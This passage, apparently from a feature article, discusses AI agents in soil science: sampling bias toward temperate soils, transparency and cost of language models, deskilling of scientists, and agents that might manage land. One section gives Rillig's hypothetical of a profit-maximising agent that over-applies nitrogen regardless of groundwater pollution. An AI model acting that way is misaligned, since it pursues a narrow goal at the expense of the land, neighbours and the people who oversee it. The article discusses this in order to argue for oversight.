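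More data from temperate soils won't fix the problem if tropical soils work differently. The 1:1 clays of many tropical soils can hold much less carbon than 2:1 clays, according to Six and colleagues. An agent that took its carbon storage limit from studies of European soils could therefore tell a farmer in Brazil or Uganda that her soil can store three times as much carbon as it actually can, and she might sign a carbon contract based on that estimate.

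When tundra soil thaws, decay can speed up far more than the warming alone would predict, because melting ice gives microbes liquid water. If decay doubles for every 10°C, warming a soil from −1°C to 1°C would raise decay by only 15%. If a model is fitted to soils that stay unfrozen, its data include no examples of the jump caused by thawing.

Agents that review literature have a version of the same problem. Derdouri and Masago (2026), in *LLM Workflow for Land-Use Prediction Evidence Synthesis*, point out that an AI-assisted review is only valid if the model has effective access to the relevant literature, however accurately it handles the papers it finds. Much of what people know about tropical soils is in regional journals and government reports, often in Portuguese, French or Indonesian. A critic agent can't notice that a report is missing if no agent has access to it, so somebody who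 knows the region has to supply it.

Before giving advice in a poorly sampled region, researchers should test the system on soils from that region. Thirty or forty local samples are too few to train a new model, but enough to show whether the existing one is badly wrong. The software can also compare each field with the training data and withhold its recommendation if the field is far outside the range of that data. Such a check would have helped with the Tasmanian moisture map, which failed in the western peatlands.

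### Transparency, cost and access

If an agent tells a farmer to delay applying fertiliser, she or her adviser should be able to find the reading, the equation and the paper behind the recommendation. *MetaBeeAI*, which presents an open-source system for extracting data from biology papers, finds that many existing approaches lack transparency and effective ways for people to oversee them. A language model can write a convincing explanation after the fact, so a scientist needs the actual record of the passages the agents retrieved, the code they ran and the hypotheses they rejected.

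She also needs to know which model they used, which can be hard to establish. Cheng and colleagues recorded the name of each model they requested but could not independently verify which version the provider ran. A company can update a model without changing its name, so another team may get different answers a month later. Researchers can avoid this by using a model whose weights they can download and keep.

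The Australian benchmark was cheap to run, at an estimated $174.64 for the whole set of answers, or about an eighth of a cent each. If a laboratory charges $15 for a carbon analysis, the same money would pay for 11 soil samples. Agents that read hundreds of papers and criticise each other over many rounds use far more computing than these one-line answers, so the benchmark doesn't show how much it costs them to generate a hypothesis.

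The price also varied about elevenfold between models, from $7.30 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $80.92 for Grok 4.6. The two did almost equally well on the pairs, but with soil data DeepSeek's average error was 6.3 grams, compared with 3.8 for Grok. A group with little money might have to accept less accurate estimates, although Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Grok on every task for less money. For many groups, having local soil data and people who can check the results will matter more than the price of a model. The regions that Schweng and colleagues found under-represented are probably short of such data, and some are probably short of such people too.

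### Fast and slow science

According to the University of Sydney proposal, agents can help both "fast" and "slow" science. Fast science includes searching papers, cleaning data and running models. Slow science includes long field experiments, and the time a scientist spends looking at a soil and wondering why it differs from the one across the road. Agents can speed up the fast part directly, but they can help the slow part mainly by giving people more time for it.

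Other fields have reported large time savings. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* cites the developers of otto-SR, an agent for systematic reviews, who say it did the equivalent of twelve years of one person's work in two days. ORGANA, an agent that runs chemistry experiments, takes about as long as a person to clean electrodes, up to six hours, but it can do this overnight, which frees the chemist to think about the problem.

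Soil scientists have tried something similar with studies of soil animals. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Rapid evidence mapping of soil fauna responses to agricultural management* (2026) describes a workflow, published in *Geoderma*, in which a language model extracts information from scientific abstracts and structures it. Researchers can use such data to build an evidence map, such as a grid with a row for each group of animals and a column for each farming practice. An empty cell for mites and cover crops, for example, would mark a gap in the research that may deserve fieldwork.

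The institute's notice gives no figures for accuracy or time saved. Abstracts are also a limited source because they tend to feature striking results. A finding that tillage made no difference to mites may appear only in a table, and the map would then show a research gap that doesn't exist.

*Human-in-the-loop large language models can accelerate biodiversity data mobilisation and synthesis* reports that language models retrieved data on land vertebrate records in the Philippines from text with over 90% accuracy, and took over 90% less time than human reviewers. For some groups of animals, though, accuracy was very low.

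That unevenness affects how much time people really save. Suppose a team needs data from 1,000 papers on soil animals, at 15 minutes a paper. By hand this takes 250 hours, and with a 90% saving it takes 25. The team then checks a random sample. If n papers contain no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about

3 / n

so 60 faultless papers put it below 5%. Checking them takes 15 hours, and the team has still saved 210 hours, or about five weeks of fieldwork. But if mites appear in only 5% of the papers, a sample of 60 will include about three of them, and the agent could be hopeless at mites without anybody noticing. To check six groups of animals separately, with 60 papers each, the team needs 90 hours. The saving falls to 135 hours, which is still worth having.

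The team may not spend those hours in the field. A university could instead ask the team for two more reviews, or decide that it needs fewer technicians. Whether agents support slow science therefore depends as much on what employers and funders reward as on the software.

The case against the claim is that people who stop doing the groundwork may lose the skill to check it. Hosseini and his co-authors argue that students and technicians become independent researchers by doing routine work. If agents take over that work, the next generation of supervisors may lack the skills to oversee it. Today's senior scientists learned these tasks by hand, so the loss might not show until they retire.

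The supply of such people in soil science was shrinking before agents arrived. *The future of soil science education at the university level* (Uchida, Krzic and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 86 of some 3,266 accredited US colleges and universities offer a bachelor's degree that prepares students to work as soil scientists. Elsewhere, soil is often one topic within a broader course, and instructors have cut back or dropped training in how to describe and classify it. China, however, has added programmes in response to public concern about pollution.

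Uchida and colleagues, one of whom works at the University of Sydney, blame the decline mainly on low enrolment and pressure on university budgets, so AI did not start it. But AI could make the decline worse if universities treat agents as a substitute for field training. Uchida and colleagues argue that students can't fully develop skills such as describing a soil profile through classroom or digital teaching alone.

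Field skills can help people catch an agent's mistakes. To judge a soil's texture, a soil scientist wets a handful, kneads it and presses it into a ribbon between thumb and finger. Clay makes a long ribbon, while sand falls apart. Suppose a map lists a field's soil as 40% fine particles, and an agent uses Hassink's equation to calculate that they can hold 18.9 grams of carbon per kilogram of soil. If the true figure is 10%, the capacity is only 7.8 grams. Someone who has learned the ribbon test could find the mistake in a minute, while someone who hasn't might check only the agent's arithmetic and miss the error because the arithmetic is correct.

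In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues directly measured skill loss among experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the drop. A soil science student who starts with agents may never acquire the kind of skill these doctors had built over years of practice.

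*Artificial intelligence and soil carbon modeling demystified*, an older review, finds that machine learning had already shifted research attention from understanding how carbon moves through ecosystems to calculating carbon figures. The Sydney proposal is partly an attempt to reverse this, since its agents are supposed to reason about mechanisms. Its success would be limited if the agents' explanations improved while fewer people could judge them.

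Hosseini and his co-authors suggest that scientists keep some entry-level work for people, much as schools still teach children to write by hand. Soil scientists could combine this with the checking that agents need anyway. In the review of soil animals, students could extract data from the sample papers without seeing the agent's answers, then compare their results with the agent's. The students would learn to read a soil study critically, and the team would get an independent measure of the agent's errors. Field courses could likewise send students to check soil texture in places where a digital map is uncertain.

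Uchida and colleagues think AI could also help in teaching by finding the gaps in each student's knowledge and setting practice questions, which would leave instructors more time for the laboratory and the field. They want it to complement soil expertise, and they cite a test in which the best of five language models answered only about 65% of the questions in Iran's entrance exam for soil science doctorates. That result dates from 2025, and newer models would probably score higher, but a written exam can't test whether someone can judge a soil by hand.

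### Agents that manage land

An agent that advises researchers produces text or code, so somebody has a chance to reject a bad hypothesis before it affects a field. An agent that manages land might open an irrigation valve or send out a fertiliser spreader, and a person who checks the next morning is too late to stop it. The Sydney proposal is mainly about research, although its early warnings for land managers are closer to decisions made in the field.

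In *Are future soils increasingly controlled by artificial agents?*, the soil ecologist Matthias Rillig (2026) considers what might happen if agents took charge of soils. He stresses that this is not happening yet, though robotic farming is an early step towards it. He expects farm and city soils to come first, because people already manage them closely, and thinks the likely goals are storing carbon, growing crops and cleaning up pollution.

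His main concern is that an agent might pursue a narrow goal. As an invented example, suppose an agent trying to maximise a farm's profit is deciding whether to add another 20 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. The fertiliser costs $20 and should produce $25 worth of extra wheat, so the agent spreads it. Its calculation would be the same even if half the nitrogen washed into the groundwater. The farm's owner or a regulator could add a charge of $1 for each kilogram lost. The extra fertiliser would then lose $5, so the agent would not spread it.

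Nitrate is a relatively easy case because sensors can detect it and people can put a price on it. Rillig worries most about soil biodiversity, which has neither a continuous sensor nor an agreed price. Goals can also conflict, and he suggests that storing more carbon might make soil-borne diseases harder to control. An agent whose only goal is to store carbon might keep a field too wet for most crops, because waterlogging slows decay, and the soil could start releasing methane.

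Farmers also harm soil life in pursuit of short-term profit, so an agent would not necessarily be worse than the person it replaces. Rillig isn't sure there is reason for concern, because so much depends on how people design the agents, and he thinks agents that clean up pollutants could do a lot of good. But agents could increase the scale of mistakes, because a thousand farms that run the same agent may all make the same mistake in the same week, whereas individual farmers make different ones.

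He calls for careful observation, oversight and regulation, without saying what the rules should be. One sensible rule would be to supervise agents more closely when the soil would take longer to recover from a mistake. A day of unnecessary irrigation usually does little lasting harm, so an agent could manage the valve within a fixed limit. A heavy machine on wet ground can leave the subsoil compacted for decades, so a person should approve each pass. Advice needs similar care, because a farmer who follows every recommendation without question is in effect letting the agent manage her land.

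### Responses from other scientists

The programme of the July seminar listed Rattan Lal and Madlene Nussbaum, a data scientist at Utrecht University. 科学网 published its announcement of the seminar the day before, and neither Lal nor Nussbaum appears to have published a commentary since. Nussbaum's view on the limits of the tools would be especially useful, because her work on statistical mapping emphasises reproducible analysis and assessing uncertainty.

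Cheng and colleagues cite the Sydney paper in passing, grouping it with studies that assess language models on tasks such as synthesizing literature and generating hypotheses. They contrast these studies with established methods of predicting soil carbon, which researchers evaluate against field observations. They don't present this as a criticism of the paper, but it is a fair description of the trial, in which nobody took a soil sample.
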